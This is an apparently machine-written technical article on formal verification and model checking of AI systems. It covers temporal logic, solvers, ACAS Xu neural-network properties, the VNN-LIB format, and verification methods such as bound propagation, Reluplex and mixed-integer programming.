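# Formal verification and model checking of AI systems

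## What formal verification is and what it can promise about an AI system

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving or refuting statements about it. They date from the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd, C.A.R. Hoare and Peter Naur worked out how to reason about programs in logic. Intel, Microsoft and Amazon now use them on hardware and software, and aircraft makers use them on flight software. Researchers have applied them to artificial intelligence more recently, including trained neural networks, cars and robots that contain such networks, and software agents driven by language models.

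Formal verification starts with a precise description of a system and a statement of what it must or must not do, called the specification or property. The verifier then either proves that the property holds for every behaviour the description allows, or produces a counterexample, a concrete input or sequence of steps that violates it. In her review article *Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing writes the question as E, M ⊨ P, which asks whether system M, working in environment E, satisfies (⊨) property P. For a self-driving car, M is the car with its vision network, E is the traffic, roads and pedestrians around it, and P might be that the moving car never comes within a metre of a pedestrian.

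All three letters stand for descriptions. Even if the proof is flawless, the car can still hit someone because E left out cyclists or because the software in the car differs from the software in M. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, lists what a proof depends on: the property, the model, the assumptions, the abstractions, and the match between the formal object and the deployed system. The paper treats these as the conditions that give a proof its meaning rather than as weaknesses, which seems right as long as someone writes them down.

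### Testing and proof

Testing samples a system's behavior, so a run without failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If a company runs an agent through 10,000 independent trials and sees no failure, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%, because at that rate a clean run of that length would happen only about one time in twenty. The general bound for n clean trials at confidence c is 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n), which appears in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems. At 95% confidence, 29 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1% and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction requires about ten times as many trials.

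At that bound of 0.03%, an agent that handles a million messages a day would fail 300 times a day. The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Ten thousand messages from cooperative users put no limit on the failure rate among users who are trying to break the agent, since those users look for inputs that make it fail.

A proof has no sample size. It covers every case that the model and the assumptions admit, including cases that nobody thought to try.

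### Model checking on a small example

Model checking is the automatic exploration of all states of a model to decide whether it satisfies a property. For example, an agent that sends messages on someone's behalf might move each message from idle to drafted, then to approved by a human, then to sent. The property to check is that no message is sent before it is approved. If a developer adds a time-out that moves a message straight from drafted to sent, in case the approver is on holiday, the model violates this property.

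The checker starts at idle and follows every step the model allows. Because the rule depends on earlier steps, it also records whether approval has happened. From idle the only step leads to drafted. From drafted, one step leads to approved and another, the time-out, leads to sent. The time-out sends the message without approval, so the search stops and returns the trace *idle, drafted, sent*, which shows the developer the fault. Without the time-out, the search visits all four reachable states and finds no violation, which proves that the model obeys the rule.

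Testing could easily miss this bug. If the time-out fires on one message in 100,000, a test of 10,000 messages has about a 90% chance of never triggering it. Model checking covers the time-out however rarely it happens, because the model includes it as a possible step.

The checker needs the rule in a form it can evaluate, usually temporal logic, which expresses statements about change over time. Amir Pnueli proposed using it for programs that run indefinitely. The basic operators are G (always), F (at some point), X (at the next step) and U (until). "Never send before approval" becomes (¬sent U approved) ∨ G ¬sent, which means the message either stays unsent until approval or is never sent. The clause after ∨ is easy to forget, but U alone requires that approval eventually arrives. Without the clause, the checker would report a violation when a human rightly ignored a draft.

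The rule is a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually does. For example, G(drafted → F sent) requires that every drafted message is eventually sent. Suppose the developer deletes the time-out, and the model now includes an approver who may never answer, represented by a step from drafted back to drafted. The safety rule still holds, but the liveness rule fails. The counterexample is a message that stays drafted forever, which no finite test could show. The developer presumably added the time-out to prevent this. Somebody still has to decide what should happen to an unanswered draft, since model checking can't determine that.

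Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently devised model checking in the early 1980s. Until then, verification mostly meant writing proofs by hand. According to *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, this worked for small programs, but the proofs became too hard to construct for large ones. For Clarke and Emerson's branching-time logic, the running time of model checking grows only in proportion to the size of the state graph times the length of the formula.

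The graph can grow exponentially with the number of components, a problem called state explosion. A system of n components with m states each may have mⁿ combined states, so ten components with ten states each may have 10¹⁰. Checkers that store every state individually can handle about a million states. Symbolic model checking, which represents whole sets of states with one compact structure, handled more than 10²⁰ states and later more than 10¹²⁰. These results depend on the regularity of circuits and protocols, and there is little reason to expect the same compression from a table of trained weights.

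The other main remedy is abstraction, which uses a simpler model that covers every behaviour of the real system and possibly others. In the message example (with neither the time-out nor the silent approver), one can merge idle and drafted into a single state, "unapproved". The safety rule holds in this smaller model and therefore in the original, by a theorem that Clarke proved with Orna Grumberg and David Long. The rule that every message eventually goes out fails in the smaller model, because the old step from idle to drafted has become a loop where a message can stay forever. The original has no such loop, so the counterexample is spurious. A technique called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automatically tests each counterexample against the original system and, if it is spurious, splits the merged state and tries again.

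### Solvers, approximations and proofs

Much of this work relies on solvers for logical formulas. The Boolean satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A typical solver picks a variable, guesses a value, works out what follows from the guess, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, and the problem is NP-complete, which most theorists take to mean that no method is fast on every instance. Yet Nordstrom (2015) reports that solvers handle real instances with millions of variables. Bounded model checking uses these solvers by encoding "the system violates the property within k steps" as one large formula, so that any solution the solver finds is a counterexample.

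Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, extends SAT to formulas that contain arithmetic and other theories. The survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* gives the example ¬(a ≥ 3) ∧ (a ≥ 3 ∨ a ≥ 5). The SAT solver treats "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" as unrelated true-or-false variables and finds a solution in which the first is false and the second is true. An arithmetic solver rejects this solution, since no number is at least 5 and below 3, and adds the clause "a ≥ 3 or not a ≥ 5". The SAT solver then finds no solution, so the original formula has none. Splitting the work this way is useful for neural networks, whose behaviour combines arithmetic with many yes-or-no cases.

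Abstract interpretation, a theory Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the late 1970s, computes approximations that include every value a program can produce. The simplest version replaces each number with an interval. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10 and a program computes y = x − x. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both terms are the same x and puts y between −10 and 10. This interval contains the true value, 0, so anything proved about every value in it is true of the program. But the analysis cannot prove that y is at most 5, so checking that property raises a false alarm. Giving up this precision lets the analysis handle larger programs. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021), the analyser Astrée checks avionics programs of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms.

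Theorem proving builds a deductive argument from axioms and has a program check each step. In an interactive proof assistant such as Coq, a person guides the argument and a small trusted core checks it. The method is not limited to finite systems, so it can establish that a protocol is correct for any number of participants. The best-known example in software is CompCert, a compiler with a Coq proof that the compiled program matches its source, provided that the source has no undefined behaviour. Writing these proofs is laborious, which is one reason to want help from machine learning. Stock, Dunkelau and Mashkoor (2024), in *Application of AI to formal methods*, mapped 189 studies from 2019 to 2023 and found the work concentrated on theorem proving.

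A *sound* verifier never reports a false property as proved. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always produces either a proof or a counterexample. Interval analysis is sound but incomplete. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is also sound. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that decides correctness for every program, so each tool must lack full automation, generality or completeness. Complete methods exist for restricted cases such as finite-state models and neural networks of fixed size built from simple pieces, though their running time can grow exponentially.

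Urban and Miné describe soundness as the requirement common to all formal methods, but they note that some tools are sound only for an idealised program, such as one that computes with exact real numbers when the actual machine rounds.

### Why a neural network has no readable program

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, that function is max(0, z), so negative sums become zero (the neuron is "off") and positive ones pass through unchanged (the neuron is "on"). For example, with inputs a and b, two neurons can compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). If the output layer adds the two, the network computes |a − b|, the distance between the inputs. Within any one on/off pattern the network is linear, so inequalities can describe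 it exactly.

A person chose the weights in that toy and can explain what each neuron is for. In a real network, a training procedure adjusts thousands, millions or billions of weights until the outputs fit the examples. The code that runs the trained network is short and readable, a loop of multiplications, additions and comparisons. An engineer could prove that this code never overflows without learning whether the network recognises a stop sign. The weights determine the network's behaviour, but they have no variable names and no parts with a stated purpose. Wing's article describes a deep network, crudely, as a structure of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. In a lecture also titled *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2025) added that the network is a function over real numbers, whereas ordinary programs mostly work over discrete values.

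To verify ordinary code like a sorting routine, a person supplies an invariant, such as "after k rounds the first k items are in order", and proves the routine piece by piece. Nobody knows how to write an invariant like that for the twelfth layer of an image classifier, so the verifier has to treat the whole network as one large formula and check properties of its inputs and outputs. A network of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons, which is a tiny network by current standards.

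For a learned model, Wing replaces the environment E with D, a description of both the data at hand and the data the model will meet later, so the claim to prove becomes D, M ⊨ P. A vision system only needs to work on distributions of images that the world can produce, but someone must specify which those are. Assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones that went into building the model, in which case the proof will have the same gaps as the training set. Wing suggests checking D separately by statistical means, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and refining it. Both are research proposals. Writing a usable property is a large enough problem to need separate treatment.

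### What kind of guarantee, and when

"Verified" can refer to quite different claims. The table gives four of them for the message agent, with invented figures.

| Kind of guarantee | For the message agent | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| For all inputs or behaviours | No run of the model ever sends before approval | The model includes every step the real agent can take |
| Up to a bounded depth | No run sends before approval within 20 steps | The same, and step 21 is open |
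| Probability computed from a model | Each draft goes out unapproved with probability 0.001 | The probabilities in the model are right |
| Statistical bound from samples | With 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of messages go out unapproved | The trials are independent and match the conditions of use |

Bounded checks can mislead a careless reader. Clarke cites a circuit with 9,510 memory elements in which the shortest bug was 37 steps long. A solver found it in 69 seconds, but a check that stopped at 36 would have come back clean. The computed probability is exact arithmetic on numbers that may themselves be guesses, and small values add up: at 0.001 per draft, the chance of at least one unapproved message in 1,000 drafts is about 63%. (Probabilistic model checking does such sums for systems with millions of states.)

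*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) ranks similar options by rising cost and rigour, from simulation through probabilistic bounds, run-time monitors and bounded model checking to theorem proving. The ranking is convenient for planning, but a run-time monitor does not really belong between two kinds of proof, because it acts while the system is running rather than beforehand.

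At design time, an engineer can explore every behaviour of a model of the system and still change the design. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) places model checking and theorem proving mainly at this stage, and recommends verification during operation where no adequate model exists in advance. At run time, the verifier monitors the actual system, so it needs no full model, but it can check only the current run and must act before harm occurs. At inspection time, someone examines a finished or deployed model to learn what it does, for instance which features of a loan application were enough to determine the decision.

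A proof about a neural network applies only to the weights it was proved for, so retraining voids it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) addresses this problem with a tool that regenerates the written safety argument whenever a specification or its verification result changes. The paper demonstrates the design-time part of its approach on a nuclear inspection robot but only proposes the run-time and later stages.

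### The case that proponents make

The main argument for formal verification is reliability. Wing argues that a proof can cover a huge or infinite set of behaviours, which nobody could test one by one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agent safety, contrasts verification with safety training and security engineering. A model trained to behave safely can still produce an unsafe output, and no formal procedure rules this out. Security engineering measures how much a defence reduces successful attacks but does not prove a limit on them. The survey also claims that any plan verified as safe is safe, which is too strong because verification covers only the plan as modelled. It more soundly recommends using training to make violations rare and a formal monitor to stop the rest, inside a system hardened against attacks on the monitor.

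Some direct evidence for coverage comes from avionics. Cofer, Whalen and Miller describe two teams that evaluated the same set of requirements, one by model checking and the other by testing. The model-checking team found twelve errors and the testing team found none, and model checking took a third less time. This is a single comparison, reported by people who were building a model-checking framework. Their framework handled integers and fixed-point numbers, but they left to future work floating-point numbers and non-linear functions, which make up almost all of a neural network.

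Proponents also argue that formal methods bring understanding. An expert group of the European Commission drew up seven requirements for trustworthy AI, among them robustness, transparency and accountability. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, treats these as what a system needs and formal methods as a popular way to provide it. Writing a property down requires deciding what a phrase like "behaves safely" means, and other people can then dispute that decision. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes AJPF, a tool that checks the actual program a certain type of agent will run against properties such as "the agent eventually believes that it has reached the goal location". The paper suggests translating such formulas into plain language so that stakeholders with no training in logic can judge whether the verified property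 is the one they wanted.

It is less clear how much a proof teaches anyone. In slides from 2006, Clarke listed the supposed drawbacks of model checking and wrote "Bogus!" beside the claim that proving a program helps you understand it. The same slides list diagnostic counterexamples among the method's advantages. That fits the message agent, where the trace led directly to the time-out, while the later "no violation" result increased confidence but didn't improve understanding.

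For a neural network, the counterexample is usually an input, such as an image with a few altered pixels that the network misclassifies. It shows that the property fails but can't identify a faulty line of code, because the network's behavior is learned rather than written line by line. Wing's article leaves open what a counterexample for a learned model should be and how an engineer should use one to repair the model.

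## Stating what must be proved

Requirements are usually written as sentences, such as "the aircraft must turn if another one is about to hit it", but a verifier needs formulas. Whoever writes the formula must decide which measurements represent "about to hit", what limits to set on them, and which outputs count as turning. If any of these decisions is wrong, the verifier will prove or refute something other than the intended requirement.

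### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether to turn and how sharply. According to *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR verification platform, the system became the usual benchmark because it has few inputs and each has a clear meaning. The advice originally came from a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 neural networks that could replace the table in less than 3 MB.

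Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. Two other quantities determine which network runs. They are the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds).

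Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient, because the inputs are continuous and faults can lie between the tested points. They wrote ten properties instead. Property 1 requires that if the intruder is distant and much slower, the COC score stays below a fixed threshold:

ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ score(COC) ≤ 1500

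Property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, COC is not the best advisory:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ score(COC) > the lowest of the other four scores

The inequalities cover a much narrower range of situations than the sentence suggests. "Directly ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees to either side, and "approaching" means a heading within 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite, but only on one side. Angles run from −π to π, so an intruder whose heading is one degree from exactly opposite on the other side has ψ ≈ −3.12 and falls outside the property. If COC ties for the lowest score, the property is satisfied under the formula in the CAISAR tutorial's text but violated under the tutorial's code.

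### Types of property

Both examples are input-output rules, which have the form "for every input in region R, the output lies in set S". Writing one requires an expert who knows what the answer should be throughout a region. If the network f approximates a function g that someone can compute, a stronger rule can require |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ t for every x in the region. In a talk published by MathWorks, the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace describes splitting a small, bounded input space into regions and checking this rule in each. The rule would suit a network that replaces a lookup table, but it can't be written for photographs because there is no such g.

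*Local robustness* is the property that no input within a set distance of a given input changes a network's classification. For a network f that picks the class with the highest score, an input x and a distance ε, the formula is:

∀x′: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate. For an image, ε = 1/255 lets each colour value move up or down by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For a 32×32-pixel colour image, this allows up to about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ different images, and a proof covers all of them.

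The robustness formula does not include the image's true label. This makes it easy to write for any classifier, but a network that labels every image "cat" satisfies it. The 2026 edition of the annual competition for neural network verifiers included two small image classifiers that label only about 60% of test images correctly (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When such a network mislabels an image, a robustness proof around that image guarantees the same wrong label for all its neighbours.

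Someone also has to choose ε. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one ACAS Xu network. For one point, they found an input within 0.05 that changed the advisory, and proved that there was none within 0.025. Three of the other four points were robust at 0.1. They concluded that the acceptable distance has to be set separately for each point.

No classifier that assigns more than one class can be locally robust at every input, because a tiny change to an input beside a decision boundary can change its class. Katz and colleagues therefore define global robustness using scores instead of classes, requiring that each output differ by at most ε between any two inputs within δ of each other. They encode this property with two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons, and they could prove it only for small networks.

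*Monotonicity* also compares two runs, requiring that f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. One of the competition's benchmarks requires this property for networks that predict how many rows a database query will return, where a larger input should not produce a smaller estimate.

Collins Aerospace has applied several of these types to aircraft maintenance. Its networks read a series of sensor measurements from a component, such as a bearing or a pump, and estimate the component's remaining useful life. No formula gives the true remaining life, so the properties constrain how the estimate behaves. Ladner and colleagues list three kinds:

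- Robustness properties vary between 2 and 16 input values by 5% to 40% around a recorded point.
- Monotonicity properties shift the readings by 5% to 20%; the idea is that the estimated life should not rise as the signs of wear increase.
- If-then properties require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs fall in given ranges.

The robustness and monotonicity properties apply around points drawn at random from a test set. Each proof covers the whole neighbourhood of a point, but the points are only a sample. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a collaboration between the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, investigated how such methods could support the approval of machine-learning systems. Slides by Collins Aerospace (2023) list stability, robustness and monotonicity as the properties the project verified on this case.

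*Temporal rules* govern sequences of steps, like the message agent's rule about approval. "The aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other" becomes G(distance > 500). "Never refund an order twice" becomes G(refund → X G ¬refund), meaning that no refund follows an earlier one. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties is temporal, because each concerns a single calculation by a single network. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that proving safety over time also requires a model of how the aircraft move.

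### Requirements that resist a formula

To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, one would need a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could use it in place of the network. Labelled photographs give the answer for only finitely many images. Using a second network as the definition leaves open whether that network is correct.

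Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest specifying the whole system rather than its learned component. For example, a car must keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This rule can be stated in terms of positions, which a model of the road can contain, without referring to the learned component. An engineer can then work out which recognition errors would cause the car to break the rule. This approach seems right, but the rule still needs care because, read literally, it would stop the car from entering a tight garage.

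"Does no harm" is harder to specify, because harm depends on who is affected, over what period and compared with what alternative. Suppose the message agent sends an approved message that ends a supplier's contract. The user gets what they asked for, but the supplier is worse off. The formal model of the agent contains nothing about the supplier, so no formula over its states can express the harm. Engineers can write substitutes, such as "no message goes to an address outside the company" or "no payment exceeds €500". A checker can decide each of these, but people have to judge whether together they are enough to rule out harm.

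### Five challenges

Specification is one of five challenges that Seshia and colleagues identified for verified AI. The others concern the environment, the learned components, the computational engines and the design process.

*Environment.* A device driver has a well-defined interface to its surroundings, but for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. A model that allows other drivers to do anything produces too many false alarms. Seshia and colleagues proposed deriving assumptions about the environment that guarantee safety and that the car can monitor as it drives, but they had managed this only in simple cases. The competition's benchmarks mostly avoid the problem by using input ranges, or a small model of the physics, as the environment. The problem remains largely unsolved for open roads.

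Specification has made clear progress where the inputs are physical quantities, as with ACAS Xu and the Collins networks. For images, the usual property is still robustness to small pixel changes, which falls far short of correct perception.

*Learned components.* In 2017, Seshia and colleagues were concerned about verifying networks with thousands of parameters. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million, though the properties covered only small changes to the input pixels. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers because the team that proposed them shrank the architecture. Seshia and colleagues were also concerned about systems that keep learning after verification, which remains a problem.

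Of these challenges, engines have seen the most progress. In 2017 Katz and colleagues needed an average of about 2.7 hours per network to prove property 1 on 41 of the ACAS Xu networks, and ran out of time on the other four. In the CAISAR tutorial, a newer prover called nnenum settles this property on one network within a ten-minute limit, but another prover, Marabou, does not.

In design for correctness, the training process would ideally produce a network that already has the property. Developers now do this on a small scale, but nothing comparable exists for a complete self-driving car. One benchmark, for example, contains a controller for a simplified two-dimensional drone. Its developers trained the controller together with a function meant to prove that the drone settles into a stable state.

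### VNN-LIB, the common format for properties

Most verifiers read properties in a language called VNN-LIB. The network comes in a separate file, usually in ONNX, a standard format for trained models, so the verifier can work on the file that the developer will deploy. The VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. For property 3, it contains the input ranges and the condition that COC scores at least as well as every other advisory (the distances are on the network's own rescaled range, and the constraints on the other inputs are left out):

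```
(assert (>= X0 -0.303531))   ; distance at least 1500 feet
(assert (<= X0 -0.298553))   ; distance at most 1800 feet
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))          ; COC at least as good as output 1
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

The property holds if no input satisfies all the constraints, and any input that does is a counterexample. If a user encodes the desired behaviour rather than its violation, the verifier returns a well-behaved input and reports it as a violation.

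*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four defects in the first version of VNN-LIB. It had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It also lacked number types and an exact definition of what a query means. It allowed only one network with one input and one output, a limit that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) also criticises. Because of this limit, users had to merge two copies of a network into one file to check monotonicity, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

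Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB supplies the grammar, the types and the definition. A query can declare several networks and constrain values inside them. It can mark two networks as identical, to express monotonicity or global robustness, or as having the same structure with different weights, to compare a network before and after retraining. The solver can then reuse results about one network for the other. ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing, so Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to a short list of things any model format must provide, including the function each model computes. They checked the standard's consistency in the proof assistant Agda.

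The new version still supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A power-grid benchmark in the competition has sines and cosines in its constraints, so its developers had to build those constraints into the network. In 2026 every benchmark in the competition's main track had a 2.0 version, and tools that did not support a construct in it used the benchmark's old version instead.

### How specifications fail, and how to test them

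A property can be *vacuous*, meaning that it holds only because its condition never occurs. Suppose the message agent has the rule G(timed out → F owner notified). Once the developer deletes the time-out, the model checker reports that the rule holds, even if the notification code is broken. For a network, swapping two limits so that the distance must be at least 1800 and at most 1500 leaves no inputs, and the verifier will prove any property. To check a network property, one can delete the output constraints from the query and run it again. If the verifier finds no input, the property is vacuous. For a temporal rule, one can ask the model checker for a run in which the condition occurs.

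Units can cause a similar failure. The ACAS Xu networks use rescaled numbers, so the threshold of 1500 in property 1 becomes about 3.99 in the file. Someone who rescaled the inputs but forgot the threshold would probably get a proof, but it would allow a score more than 370 times higher than intended.

A property can also be *too weak*. "Never send before approval" permits the agent to get approval for one text, edit it and send another. Adding G(edited → ((¬sent U approved) ∨ G ¬sent)) fixes this by requiring a fresh approval after any edit before the agent can send. Property 3 is weak in a different way. At the speeds it covers, the aircraft close at 1940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn started then moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. The proof shows that the network raises the alarm in that region, but not that it does so in time.

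Finally, a property can be *true of the model only*. Many verifiers ignore the rounding in the deployed network. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes users declare this simplification by giving the variables the type "real". Earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints slightly, so one tool could correctly prove a property that another refuted under the rules. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. Code outside the network can matter too. ACAS Xu uses separate networks for nine time values, which skip from 5 to 10 seconds, so other code must choose a network at 7 seconds, and no property of a single network covers that choice.

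The best general test of a specification is to check it against a system that someone has deliberately broken. Suppose all 45 ACAS Xu networks always give clear of conflict (COC) by far the lowest score, so that they never advise a turn. Six of the ten properties still hold, while properties 3, 4, 5 and 9 fail, as they should. But properties 3 and 4 leave out the three networks for a previous advisory of COC and 60, 80 or 100 seconds left before vertical separation is lost, and properties 5 and 9 each cover a single network outside this group. None of the ten properties would therefore detect the fault in those three networks.

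The exclusion is probably deliberate, since COC can be good advice when the aircraft have a minute or more before they reach the same height. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) applied property 3 to two of the excluded networks and found violations in both, which a reader who knows only the English version of the property would take for bugs.

Running the specification on a trusted system is also useful because it can reveal properties that are too strong. Katz and colleagues found that property 2, under which COC is never the worst advisory for a distant, slow intruder, failed on 35 of 36 networks. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so the property was too strong. A counterexample to property 8, however, showed a network disagreeing with the original lookup table, and they planned to retrain it. The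 verifier reported both failures in the same way, so people who knew the system had to determine whether the property or the network was at fault.

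## Proving a property of a trained neural network

A network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to settle whether any input in the set breaks the condition. The methods are easiest to follow on a network small enough to work through by hand. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

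h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

The property is y ≤ 2.5 for every allowed input. It is true because y never exceeds 2, but the verifier starts without that bound.

### Bounding the output

*Bound propagation* computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer, for the whole set of inputs at once. The fastest version uses intervals. The sum x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2. h2 has the same limits, so y lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the answer is "unknown".

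The interval calculation ignores how h1 and h2 are related. No input makes both equal 2, because h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1).

Linear bounds keep track of this connection. Write z for the sum that goes into a neuron. On the range from −2 to 2, the line 0.5z + 1 joins the two ends of the ReLU curve and never falls below it. Replacing both neurons by this line gives

y ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

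The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The bound improves from 4 to 3, which is still not enough to prove the property.

### Splitting into cases

The line is loose because the neuron is *unstable*, meaning it could be on or off. Once its state is fixed, the verifier can use the exact linear formula instead. *Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases by fixing whether unstable neurons are on or off. It keeps splitting and bounding cases until it has proved all of them or found a counterexample.

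Start with the first neuron. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2 ≤ 2, so this case is closed. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2, and using the line for h2 gives y ≤ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 3. That is too high, so the verifier splits this case on the second neuron:

- If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 ≤ 2.
- If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

The three cases cover every input, and y ≤ 2 in each, which proves the property. Two neurons have four on/off patterns, so the verifier avoided checking only one case here. In a network with hundreds of neurons, closing a case early can avoid an enormous number of subcases.

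Suppose the property is instead y ≤ 1.5. The linear bound x1 + 2 is largest at x1 = 1, so the verifier can try an input there, such as (1, 0). The network gives h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and y = 2, which is a counterexample. Random testing would also find one quickly, since about one in seven inputs violates this property. About one in 40,000 would violate y ≤ 1.9999. No input violates y ≤ 2.5, so only a proof can settle whether that property holds.

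### Reluplex

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. *Reluplex*, by Katz and colleagues, introduced an algorithm that handled the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. The algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Simplex gives every variable a value and repairs violated limits one at a time, until all of them hold or one cannot be repaired.

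Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, its sum z and its output h. It lets them disagree for a while, and treats h ≠ ReLU(z) as one more thing to repair. Suppose it looks for an input with y ≥ 1.6, which would refute y ≤ 1.5. One possible run goes like this:

1. Every variable starts at 0, so y is too low. The algorithm raises it to 1.6 by raising h1 to 1.6.
2. Now h1 disagrees with its sum, x1 + x2, which is still 0. The algorithm raises the sum to 1.6, which pushes x1 to 1.6.
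3. This is over the limit for x1, so the algorithm lowers x1 to 1 and raises x2 to 0.6.
4. The other sum, x1 − x2, is now 0.4, so h2 has to become 0.4, which makes y equal to 2. Everything fits, and (1, 0.6) is a counterexample.

The run contains no case split. Simply encoding each ReLU as "either on or off" can force a solver to try every on/off pattern. Reluplex splits a neuron only after repairing it five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment.

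Reluplex also tightens limits as it runs, and it can work backwards from the output. Suppose some input gives y > 2.5. Neither neuron can exceed 2, so each must be above 0.5, and both are therefore on. Then y = 2x1 ≤ 2, a contradiction. This proves the original property without splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough for the tightened limits to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

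When a case turns out to be impossible, Reluplex identifies the split that caused the contradiction. For example, if the search is eight splits deep and the fifth caused it, Reluplex undoes the last three immediately.

Katz and colleagues compared several solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none, and Yices and MathSAT answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three within a second and timed out on the rest. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Every query had a solution, so the comparison didn't measure how well the solvers prove that none exists.

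The harder test was proving the ten ACAS Xu properties. For property 1, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits over the 41 networks it finished, or roughly 37,000 per network, which is a tiny fraction of the possible on/off patterns. These results are now mainly of historical interest because newer tools are much faster, but Reluplex's two main ideas, avoiding splits and using bounds to fix neurons as on or off, are still in use.

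### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode each unstable ReLU with one extra variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's sum z lies between l and u, the constraints are

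h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2. Setting a = 1 turns the last constraint into h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. Setting a = 0 gives h ≤ 0, so h = 0. The encoding is exact, and the solver can maximise y.

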